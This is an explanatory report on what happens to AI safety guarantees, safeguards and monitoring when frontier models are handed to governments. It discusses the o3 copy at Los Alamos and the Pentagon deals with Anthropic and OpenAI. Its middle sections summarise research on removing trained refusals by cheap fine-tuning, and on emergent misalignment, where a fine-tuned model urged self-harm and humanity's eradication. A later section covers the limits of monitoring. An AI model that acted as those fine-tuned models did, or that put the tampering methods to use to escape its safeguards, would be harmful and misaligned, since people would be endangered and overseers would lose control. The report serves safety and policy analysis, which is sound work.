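# Safety obligations when AI models are handed over to governments

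## What a government receives when it receives an AI model

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, able to write, code and reason about almost any subject. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most customers use them over the internet, sending questions to a model that runs on computers the company owns or rents. Governments buy this service too, but they do some of their most sensitive work on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the internet or to any supplier. A model can work there only if someone brings a copy inside. The company that built the model may then be unable to see how people use it, to repair it or to switch it off. The company's promises about the safety of its own service may not hold for the copy.

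### The transfer to Los Alamos

One such transfer has a fairly detailed public record. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, announced in January of that year that it would install OpenAI's o-series models on a supercomputer named Venado. These are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Venado would then move to a classified network, where Los Alamos would share it with researchers from two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The delivery came in May. Joshua Keating's April 2026 Vox article, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, reports that an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, the numbers that make up the model.

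Keating dates Venado's move to the classified network to August 2025, but the laboratory's own dates are vaguer. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), dated 8 May, describes the machine as already on its way there. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) wrote that the move had happened "earlier this year" and that Venado was now running o3. Whatever the exact order, by the end of that summer scientists at three weapons laboratories had o3 on a closed system. They use it from their desktop computers, as they would any chatbot, and the laboratory listed the ageing of plutonium among the subjects they use it to study. In a later podcast, Anderson, Keating and Patja's *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (2026), Keating said that the machine is now used mainly for nuclear weapons research.

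The terms of the arrangement are much harder to find. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) said that the company would deploy the model with Microsoft, and promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) described Venado as a shared resource for the weapons laboratories and added nothing about control. Neither announcement specified who may retrain o3 on the laboratory's data, who decides when a newer model replaces it, or whether OpenAI can demand its copy back. They also didn't specify whether laboratory staff can read the weights or only use them, or whether OpenAI continued to review use cases after the work became classified.

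Even the recipient is more complicated than "the government". A contractor, Triad National Security, manages Los Alamos for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. It is reasonably clear from Keating's report that the people in charge of Venado decide who gets to use it. When they moved the machine, some unclassified research projects lost access.

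### Weights, and what it takes to run them

The *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for a group of governments, defines weights as the mathematical parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. A large model has billions of them. Training adjusts them step by step until the model does well on its training data, and they stay fixed once training stops. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The result is a set of files that a person can carry into a building.

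To run a model, an operator loads its file of weights into the memory of specialised chips, such as the 2,560 Nvidia chips in Venado. A program then converts the user's text into numbers, passes them through the weights and converts the result back into text, one fragment of a word at a time. The operator also builds the rest of the service, such as user accounts, a chat window and records of who asked what. None of this requires contact with the developer, so a government with suitable chips, competent engineers and a readable copy of the weights can run a model for as long as the hardware lasts.

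Using a model does not change its weights. If a scientist pastes a secret document into a conversation, the model will draw on it only for the length of that conversation. Changing the weights takes fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data. A laboratory might fine-tune a model on decades of its own test results so that the model handles the laboratory's jargon and methods better. Developers also fine-tune models, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model to produce answers that human raters score highly. Much of a model's polite and cautious manner comes from this training.

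### Safeguards inside the weights and around them

Safe behaviour that comes from training is a built-in safeguard. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent because its weights make a refusal the likely output. This kind of safeguard goes wherever the weights go, so o3 arrived at Los Alamos with whatever refusals OpenAI had trained into it.

It is also fallible. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions one project that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, each using a request worded to make the model break its developer's rules. Developers therefore add external safeguards. A separate program called a classifier checks what goes in or comes out and flags or blocks dangerous material. Logs record use, staff review suspicious cases, and the company closes the accounts of people who abuse the service. OpenAI's promised review of use cases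 at Los Alamos is also an external safeguard, since it depends on people looking at what the model is used for. None of these safeguards are in the weights, so a recipient that gets only the weights has to build its own or do without.

Fine-tuning can weaken or remove a model's built-in safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects research showing how little this can take. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues did similar damage with roughly a hundred examples. Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safety behaviour, which probably matters more for governments. A laboratory that fine-tunes a model on corrosion measurements may unintentionally end up with a model that refuses less, and will not know unless it tests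 for this.

Llama 2 is an old model, and developers have since looked for safeguards that survive tampering. The most promising approach removes dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. The *International AI Safety Report* cites evidence that this resists hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. OpenAI used some of the newer techniques on its openly published gpt-oss models, and reported that even versions it had deliberately fine-tuned for harm stayed below its thresholds for high capability. These safeguards are real progress against a lone criminal, but they do less against a weapons laboratory, which already has the missing knowledge in its files and may want a model that has it too.

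### Five powers over a model

"Control" of a model is too coarse a term for these cases because it covers several powers that different parties can hold. This section distinguishes five of these powers.

1. To hold the weights is to have a copy in readable form. An encrypted copy counts only for a party that also has the key.
2. To run the model is to decide on which computers it works, who uses it and for what. Whoever runs it also decides which external safeguards are in place.
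3. To modify the model is to change its weights, usually by fine-tuning, and with them the built-in safeguards.
4. To update the model is to replace it with a newer version, or to repair the software around it. A government may be free to install updates and still have none to install, since only the developer can produce the next version.
5. To withdraw the model is to end its use, by cutting off access, by refusing to renew a key, or by getting every copy deleted.

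Each of these can be a right, a practical ability, or both. A government with readable weights on its own disks is able to fine-tune the model even if its contract forbids it. Conversely, a government that does not have the weights can ask the developer to make the change. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported on a contract document in which the US military sought a version with "minimal refusal rates", a clause that OpenAI says it rejected.

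In the strict sense, a handover is a transfer after which the government, rather than the developer, decides how the model is run and changed. The weights of o3 were carried to Los Alamos in briefcases, and the laboratory controls access to the machine, but outsiders cannot tell whether this was a handover without knowing who may modify or replace the model.

### From an internet connection to a published file

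The *International AI Safety Report* arranges access to models in seven steps, from a model that no outsider can use to one whose weights, data and code anyone may download and change. The scale suits commercial and public releases, but it goes directly from models that customers use through the developer's interface to models that anyone can download. Most of what governments negotiate for falls between these two steps. The table covers these intermediate arrangements and shows who usually has each power, though a contract can change almost any entry.

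| Arrangement | Holds readable weights | Runs the model | Modifies it | Updates it | Can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access over the internet | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, at once |
| Vendor-run government cloud | Developer or cloud company | The vendor, under government security rules | Developer | Vendor, often after government approval | Vendor, within the contract |
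| Air-gapped system run by a contractor | Contractor | Contractor, on government orders | Whoever the contract names | Developer supplies, contractor installs | Government; developer only through people on site |
| Encrypted weights on government premises | Developer, through the key | Government, while the key works | Developer | Developer supplies, government admits | Developer, if the key needs renewal |
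| Readable weights with the right to modify | Government | Government | Government | Developer supplies, government chooses | Government; developer only by legal claim |
| Openly published weights | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone may install or ignore | Nobody |

A government with ordinary internet access to a model has little power over it beyond choosing what to ask and deciding when to stop paying. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through an online service, which gives them some ability to modify it while the developer keeps the weights. This carries risk. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* covers work by Zhan and colleagues, who used such a service to remove the protections from a closed model. However, the developer can inspect the training data and shut the service down, which it could not do if it had given away readable weights.

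In a government cloud, the servers are separate from those of other customers and the staff may hold security clearances, but a company still runs the model. If the system is air-gapped, the developer can't monitor the model remotely. Someone has to install updates by hand and carry out any logs, and the developer's decisions have no effect until a person on site acts on them. Encryption can restore some of the developer's control if the hardware decrypts the weights only inside a protected chip and periodically needs a new key.

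A government that receives readable weights and the right to modify them has everything except the ability to make new versions. Open publication goes further by also removing the customer relationship. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, assumes that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and looks for other places where export rules could still be effective. This loss of control extends to fixes, because a company can roll out a fix to everyone who uses a model it hosts, but cannot make anyone adopt a fix for a model whose weights it has published.

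One government department can use several of these arrangements at once. OpenAI is giving about 2,000 researchers on the US Department of Energy's Genesis programme, at national laboratories and universities, $4 million worth of access to its coding tool, Codex. The department's weapons laboratories have o3 on Venado. In August 2026 the department also invited partners to help it produce its own open-weight models for science (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026). One needs to know which of these systems is meant before asking whether the department "has" OpenAI's technology or how safe its AI is.

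### Why the location of a model does not settle who controls it

It is tempting to read the table as a journey from the company's building to the government's, with control moving along with the hardware. The encrypted system breaks that pattern. The machine stands in a government basement behind government guards, and the developer can still stop it by declining to renew a key. Conversely, a ministry that rents servers in a commercial data centre and loads readable weights onto them has more power over its model, although the building belongs to someone else. It can fine-tune tonight and ask nobody. (The owner of the data centre can cut the electricity, which is a different dependence and one that a second copy elsewhere would cure.)

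A third party can also have power over access to a model, even if neither the developer nor the customer gave it that power. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), the company said it had disabled both models for all customers to comply, though it did not think the concern behind the order justified that step. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on building AI that an organisation can fully control, dates the suspension to 12 June and notes that the government later lifted the restrictions. The models ran on the developer's side throughout, but the government's legal authority over the company determined whether customers could use them.

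Some conclude that a government should accept nothing less than readable weights. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (April 2026) argues that a state needs models that no vendor can withdraw and that its own staff can fine-tune on classified data without the vendor's involvement. The argument relies on a phrase in emerging US procurement rules, "irrevocable government use rights", which the paper interprets as effectively a demand for open weights. That interpretation goes too far, because a government could hold an irrevocable right to use a model that runs on the vendor's servers. Such a right would give the government a strong position in court, but it would not keep the model running during the dispute or let the government change the weights.

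A government that takes over a finished model's weights can alter the model, but it lacks much of the knowledge needed to alter it well. The people who have that knowledge mostly work for the developer, and the government did not choose what went into the model's training. *Project Greenhouse* argues that existing open-weight models leave earlier dependencies unresolved, and that it can be hard to tell whether a model's behaviour fits the values of the organisation using it.

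### What the developer owed, and to which government

A developer that serves its own model can reasonably take on three obligations. It can give a guarantee, meaning a claim backed by tests, about how the model behaves and what it will refuse. It can monitor use to notice when someone misuses the model or the model goes wrong. And it can update the model to fix faults as they are found. A transfer may take away the powers the developer needs to meet each obligation. The guarantee covers a particular version of the model behind particular external safeguards, so it weakens once another party can modify the model or remove the safeguards. Monitoring requires visibility into the running system. Updates require a developer willing to keep making new versions and an operator willing to install them.

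If the developer loses one of these powers to a government, the obligation that came with the power does not automatically transfer too. Somebody has to accept the obligation and be able to carry it out. For example, Los Alamos can log every question that its scientists put to o3, but the logs only improve safety if someone with the right expertise and clearance reads them.

The answer also depends on which government receives the model. A developer's own government can issue orders to the company, as it did in June 2026, and can clear the company's researchers to advise inside secret facilities, as OpenAI's researchers were to do for the national laboratories. It also writes and enforces the rules for AI companies, so if it misuses a model, the developer may have only the courts and the legislature to turn to.

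A foreign government is in a weak position while it depends on a service, because officials in another country, who owe it nothing, can cut it off. Its position is stronger once it has readable weights. The developer and the developer's state then have little control, because the copy is beyond the reach of their courts and inspectors, and they must rely on whatever conditions they attached beforehand. It is unclear what conditions the United States would attach. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in October that the administration had not released its framework for frontier models, and that it was unclear whether the framework allows companies to share their models with foreign governments at all.

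## Which safety guarantees survive the transfer

A safety guarantee covers only the conditions under which the developer tested the model. Suppose a developer says its model refuses 98 of every 100 requests for help with a nerve agent. This means that one version of the weights, with certain filters and no access to outside documents, refused that share of a particular list of questions. If any of those conditions changes, the model may still refuse as often, but nobody has shown that it does. A handover can change all of them, including the files the model can read and the questions staff ask it.

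OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, the open-weight model it published in August 2025, show how much retraining can change a model's safety test results. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave the model long-form questions about creating biological threats. The version meant for release scored about zero because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained away the refusals and added training in biology, the model scored above their human expert baseline of roughly 20%. The first score was accurate for the model OpenAI published, but a poor guide to what the model could do after a recipient retrained it. Wallace and colleagues criticise earlier open-weight releases for testing only the released version, and Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, make the same criticism of safety research in general.

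### What travels with the weights

Developers usually combine several safeguards, and a handover affects each differently. The table assumes that the recipient gets readable weights.

| Safeguard | Does it travel with the weights? | Can the recipient remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous material left out of the training data | Yes | Yes, but only by supplying the missing material |
| Trained refusals | Yes | Yes, at little cost |
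| Classifiers | No, unless the developer delivers them as well | Yes, by not running them |
| Usage rules | Only as a promise in a contract | It can break the promise, and nothing technical stops it |
| Account enforcement | No | There is nothing to remove, since the recipient chooses its own users |

Classifiers, usage rules and account enforcement can lapse when a model runs on a closed network, even if the government does not get readable weights. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April in a lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes the military's use of the company's Claude models through a partner's platform. Once a model is in operation, Anthropic cannot access it, run classifiers on it or see directly how the military uses it. The company also cannot enforce its usage policy, which it calls "just a contractual limitation", and can influence the model only before deployment.

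Anthropic had a reason to stress its powerlessness, because the Pentagon had accused it of seeking a veto over military operations. But its description fits what one would expect of a classified network, and the admission is awkward for a company that markets itself on safety. Statements in a safety report that begin "our systems detect" or "we suspend users who" describe the developer's own service. A government can build equivalents, which may be good, but the developer's test results do not apply to them.

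Only the safeguards inside the weights remain, and their value depends on how well they withstand the recipient's changes to the model.

### How long trained refusals last

Hossain and colleagues ran one of the broadest tests of this. They applied nine kinds of tampering to each of 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with up to 8 billion parameters. For each combination of model and tampering, they ran 40 trials to find the most damaging settings. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0, for no help, to 1, for specific and convincing help. To exclude models that the tampering had simply broken, they counted only versions that kept at least 90% of their original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

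All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering, even the five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had specially hardened.

Inventors of such defences tend to report better results than outsiders can reproduce. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers often report a defence surviving thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. When other teams attacked the defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps.

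Most ministries do not want to attack their own model, so these worst-case scores overstate the damage they are likely to cause by accident. But ordinary fine-tuning can also do damage. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on harmless Wikipedia text. Some of the models had been through circuit breaking, a form of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. This defence worked well before the fine-tuning but quickly stopped working once it began.

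A developer can therefore say truthfully that its model refuses dangerous requests, and that statement can expire on the recipient's first day of fine-tuning.

### What the model never learned

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better. O'Brien and colleagues, most of them at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some, they first removed text about dangerous biology. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained two or more terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version used a classifier to keep harmless documents that the blocklist had flagged in the last phase of training.

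The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests and much worse on questions about biological threats. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on some 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of the kind of text the filter had removed. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia did not bring the knowledge back either. The people who built the filter ran these attacks themselves, which calls for some caution given the record of other defences, although they attacked their models for longer than any of the earlier studies they compared. The models were also small, and the tests measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what it takes to make a weapon.

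This method may work better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their filter became more effective as the models grew. For the largest models, it slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in computing power.

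Filtering does not stop a model from using information in a document it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer, the models used it and did well. Circuit breaking helped here, but none of the defences they tried, alone or combined, withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents. This is a serious limitation for governments, which often want a model specifically to read their own documents.

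Filtering only part of the hazardous material out of training data may achieve very little. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused an earlier filter for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way, and found that the two performed about equally well in biology. They suggest that one upside is that attackers may not gain much by putting the missing data back.

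In the most recent large example, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters, in October 2026 and said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the model's predecessor, K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

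The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But K3.1 Pro still improved on K3 by about five-sixths as much as it would have without them. The timing may explain part of this. Moonshot wrote on the Kimi website that K3.1 Pro is K3 with a great deal of further training, so cuts to that training could not remove anything K3 had already learned. Hacking also relies heavily on ordinary programming skill. When gpt-oss failed at hacking tasks, Wallace and colleagues found mostly general faults, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools, rather than gaps in its knowledge of security. Fixing those faults to improve a model's programming will probably improve its hacking too.

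K3 also showed that a model behind this kind of filter might have few safeguards of its own. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found K3's safeguards did not block offensive hacking work, and the model helped without refusing. In a separate test of exploit development by the American testers, at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), K3 scored 32%, beating the strongest earlier open-weight model. A government that takes delivery of K3.1 Pro receives Moonshot's filter intact, but it also receives a model that is much better at hacking than K3.

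### Guarantees about the worst case

A developer can also make a claim about how dangerous the model could become if someone tried hard to make it so. Because this claim sets an upper limit, it covers many possible modifications at once. OpenAI tested gpt-oss for this limit before release.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not have built such a model from scratch. They took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's own training methods. This training cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% without loss of general ability. For biology, they also gave the model specialist data and practice in searching the web. It then scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one in-house test and lower on the others. On four tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as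 o3. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

Extra training did little to improve the model's hacking. The gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and no version of the model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's internal safety advisers found that gpt-oss stayed below "High" capability in both biology and hacking, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, High means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat.

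This is the best kind of guarantee for a model that will change hands, because it remains valid after the recipient fine-tunes the model, as long as the recipient does no more than the testers did. A state may well do more, since a weapons laboratory can outspend the attacker the testers imagined and has better data than OpenAI could collect. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were small and their tools simple, and that further training on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might have raised the scores.

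The claim also depended on the model's modest ability. In July 2025, OpenAI was already treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. If a model is above the threshold before anyone modifies it, a worst-case test cannot show that it is below. Its safety then has to rest on refusals and external safeguards, and a recipient with readable weights can remove both. Since governments generally want the most capable models, they are likely to face this problem more often than people who download gpt-oss.

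### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior on subjects unrelated to the new data. Betley and colleagues discovered this when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, proposed violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. They have since produced it by fine-tuning models on wrong advice in many fields, and even on data in which each example looks innocent.

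To measure the effect, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets known to cause it and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out items on the same subject as the fine-tuning data, so that a model trained on bad medical advice would not count as broadly misaligned just for giving more of it. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers instead of bad ones.

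The controls showed almost no misalignment. This should reassure a ministry, because it suggests that fine-tuning on a narrow subject is fairly safe in this respect if the content is sound. However, models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could misbehave in very different ways. Many studies use fewer than ten questions, or around fifty, and reduce the answers to a single rate. A ministry that did the same could miss the behaviour most relevant to its own work.

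The intent implied by the fine-tuning data seems to matter a great deal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control from the original research, in which the same flawed code, presented as material for a security course, largely failed to cause broad misalignment. The paper's own experiments trace the misbehaviour to a pattern that exists in the model before fine-tuning. Blocking that pattern throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, whereas editing the weights afterwards left the tendency in place. If this holds more generally, the remedy has to be applied during fine-tuning, by whoever does it, because the original developer cannot easily correct the model later.

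Most government paperwork is presumably closer to the harmless controls than to the insecure code. But a police cyber unit's files may be full of working malware, and a health ministry's archive contains advice that doctors abandoned years ago. Nobody seems to have tested how training on such archives affects a model, and it would be worth finding out before an agency does it.

### A ministry fine-tunes its model

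Suppose a health ministry receives readable weights and the right to modify them. It fine-tunes the model on twenty years of inspection reports, guidance and letters, then connects it to a searchable archive. The developer has supplied a safety report on the original model. The table lists typical statements from such a report (the wording and figures are invented) and shows whether each can still be relied on after the ministry's changes.

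| Statement in the safety report | Does it still hold? | What the ministry has to do |
|---|---|---|
| "We removed material on biological weapons from the training data." | Yes, as a fact about the original training. The benefit shrinks if the ministry's files contain such material. | Search the new training data and the archive for it |
| "The model refuses 98% of dangerous requests." | Unknown | Repeat the test on the fine-tuned model |
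| "Our classifiers block most of the remaining cases." | No, unless the ministry runs the same classifiers | Install classifiers and test them on its own system |
| "We suspend accounts that misuse the model." | No | Decide who reviews misuse and who can cut off a user |
| "The model stayed below our danger threshold even after hostile fine-tuning." | Probably, if the ministry's data and effort fall within what the developer tried | Compare the two, and retest if the ministry went further |
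| "The model rarely gives harmful advice in ordinary conversation." | Unknown, even on subjects far from health | Test a wide range of subjects before and after fine-tuning |

The ministry has to do the retesting, or at least to see that it happens. It is the only party that has the new version, and the archive may contain patient records that it cannot show to a foreign company. The developer could not have done the work in advance. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that original developers are unlikely to foresee every modification. But they also warn that those who modify a model may know too little about it to find the risks they have introduced. One option they discuss is to require the modifier to test for new dangerous capabilities. (Whether a ministry has a legal duty to do so is a separate matter.)

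The developer should therefore hand over the materials for retesting the model along with the weights. At a minimum, this includes the test questions, the scoring rules, the original scores and a description of any hostile fine-tuning the developer tried. Developers will be reluctant to share some of this, since a good set of questions about biological weapons is itself sensitive. A national testing body could hold the questions and run them for every ministry that needs them. The British and American institutes that examined Kimi K3 already do comparable work.

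The tests could sensibly follow the study by Domingues and colleagues. The ministry would ask the model the same questions, across many subjects, before and after fine-tuning, and also measure its general competence. Otherwise it might mistake a model that has become confused for one that has become malicious, or the reverse. It should run the tests again with the archive connected, because the experiments on filtered models showed that documents can supply information left out of training. Williams and colleagues also count building software around a model as modifying it, so adding a search tool would be a reason to retest even if the weights stay the same.

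A good result on a retest would still leave some doubt. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which attempts to remove broad misalignment only hid it. The models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues. A supplier could also plant hidden behaviour before delivery, which calls for other checks. Even so, a ministry that has retested the model can make its own guarantee about the system it actually runs.

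### Fewer refusals for legitimate work

Many officials would see refusals as a defect rather than a benefit that a government might lose. An analyst who needs a summary of a captured bomb-making manual has a legitimate reason to ask, and a model that refuses is no use to her. On this view, a developer that insists on keeping its consumer safeguards in a model for a security agency misunderstands what the agency needs.

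Anthropic accepted part of this argument when it trained Claude Gov, a separate set of models for American national-security agencies. Its court filing describes these models as having different safety guardrails from standard Claude. The filing's example is classified material, which the commercial models may refuse to work with and Claude Gov has been trained to handle better. Anthropic relaxed the models' behaviour for this legitimate work but kept other limits in the contract. The usage policy, including a government-specific addendum, prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass domestic surveillance, among other things.

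Developers have a good safety reason to supply a special version of the model themselves. If the developer won't, an agency that holds the weights may fine-tune the refusals away itself, with less skill and perhaps without testing what else has changed. When the developer makes the special version, it can test the finished model and describe it in a safety report, and the agency can test the model in the form it will use. Anthropic says that the government puts every model through several layers of testing and approval before deployment, so in this case both the developer and the government test the model.

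The argument does not justify removing refusals in general. A model that will read a secret report can still decline to design a pathogen, and few officials need it to do otherwise. The "minimal refusal rates" that the US military sought from OpenAI would have been a much broader concession, covering requests that nobody had listed or justified. On a closed network, the developer also can no longer run its classifiers or suspend users, so the government's own controls have to make up for each refusal the developer trains away. An agency that asks for fewer refusals should name the tasks that the current model obstructs and show which of its own staff or systems will catch misuse of the new one.

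O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights and give trusted users access to it through a separate database. For some of this work, that may be better than loosening the model's restrictions. They had in mind companies that host their own models, but a government could set up its network the same way. Cleared biologists would query the model with the restricted database attached, and everyone else would use the same weights without it. The model would still need some training like Claude Gov's so that it doesn't refuse to discuss what it reads. But the agency would control the dangerous knowledge with the locks and access lists it already uses for its files.

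## Monitoring after delivery

Locks and access lists control who can use a model, but someone has to monitor it in operation to find out what those people do with it and what it does when acting for them. A developer that serves its own model can do this itself. After delivery to a closed network, the developer usually can't, so monitoring is left to whoever runs the model and may not happen at all.

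### What a developer sees on its own service

The fastest signal is a classifier alert, which can come before a request or an answer does any harm. But a classifier has little information about the context. For example, a mail server's owner and a spy may use identical words to ask a model to probe the server for weaknesses.

Logs supply more of the context. An agent is a model that carries out a task by running commands and using websites, and its log is a transcript of every step, often including the reasoning the model wrote. Reviewers can return to the log months later with questions nobody thought to ask at the time.

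Some misuse only becomes visible when investigators compare many conversations or accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One operator, whose activity fits public reporting on the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents tested its malware against security products and rewrote it until the products no longer recognised it. Many of the steps, such as registering a web domain or debugging a script, would each look like ordinary office work on its own. Anthropic also concluded that several groups of data thieves using different tools were part of one operation, because they shared methods and aims.

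One of these thieves used a stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks. The requests presumably looked like a legitimate customer's, so even a developer with full visibility can take a while to notice misuse.

Governments have a legitimate reason to keep developers from monitoring their use of AI models. The methods that exposed a Russian espionage campaign would also expose a government customer's own intelligence work, and Anthropic shares some of what it finds with authorities and other companies. A foreign ministry that used the service would leave a record of its concerns with a company in another country. Even a domestic agency might hesitate, because a log of everything its weapons scientists ask would be a valuable target for theft.

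### Two arrangements with the Pentagon

In its April 2026 court filing, Anthropic said it could not see how the military used Claude or run classifiers on it. It also said that it has no back door or remote kill switch, that its staff cannot log in to change or stop a running model, and that it cannot push changes without the Pentagon's approval. Anthropic engineers with security clearances can access a deployed model only if the Pentagon allows it, and the Pentagon supervises what they do.

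Anthropic argued that it could not interfere with military operations because it lacked access to its models after delivery. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the Pentagon's negotiations, responded with a declaration listing ways the company could still affect them. The appeals court upheld the Pentagon's action against Anthropic in September. A developer that had negotiated better monitoring would have found it harder to argue that it lacked access.

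OpenAI announced its own deal on 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Pentagon, the company will supply models for classified work only through the cloud. OpenAI will run the safeguards and will both run and update the classifiers. Engineers with clearances will work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". The company says these arrangements will let it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions.

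The parts of the contract that OpenAI published allow the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to "well-established safety and oversight protocols", and set limits on that use. The table quotes the main limits and lists what a monitor would need to know to recognise a breach.

| Published limit | What a monitor would need to know |
|---|---|
| The system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Whether a person approved the action, and what the policy requires |
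| No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" | Whose data it is, and what legal limits the analyst was working under |
| No use for "domestic law-enforcement activities", except as the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts military involvement in policing, and other laws permit | Who asked for the analysis, and for what purpose |
| No intentional use for "domestic surveillance" of Americans (added on 2 March) | What the user intended |

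A classifier can detect little of this. It might catch an officer who asks for a file on American protesters, but it would have more trouble with an analyst who uploads a list of telephone numbers and asks which ones were near a certain building, since the request does not show whose numbers they are or what authority the analyst has. OpenAI's safeguards may well catch flagrant breaches, but the published terms do not support the stronger claim that these safeguards can verify compliance.

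Outsiders also cannot check the monitoring. The contract clauses OpenAI quotes deal with permitted uses. OpenAI describes the cloud deployment, the classifiers and the cleared staff in its own words, without quoting any clause that guarantees them. It is therefore unclear whether the Pentagon can order OpenAI to switch off a classifier, who receives alerts, how many cleared researchers there are, or how much of the traffic they may read. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. It would need evidence to do so, and if that evidence were classified, it might not be able to tell the public why it had left.

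"Cloud-only" deployment also leaves open who would handle the alerts and the classifier updates. A cloud for classified work can itself be air-gapped, and both tasks would then fall to people inside. This agreement also does not cover the copy of o3 at Los Alamos, because that laboratory belongs to a different department.

Even so, OpenAI's arrangement is better for detecting misuse, if it works as described, because someone who understands the model is supposed to be watching it. OpenAI criticised other developers for relying mainly on usage policies in national-security work. Anthropic has described a policy that it had no means to enforce, which supports that criticism.

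### How Microsoft learned of a breach

A supplier that has the technical power to stop a government may still not know when to use it. After employees and journalists raised concerns about the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's technology in Gaza, the company announced the results of an internal review and further fact-finding by an outside firm in May 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees, read company documents and found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken the terms of service. Microsoft added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

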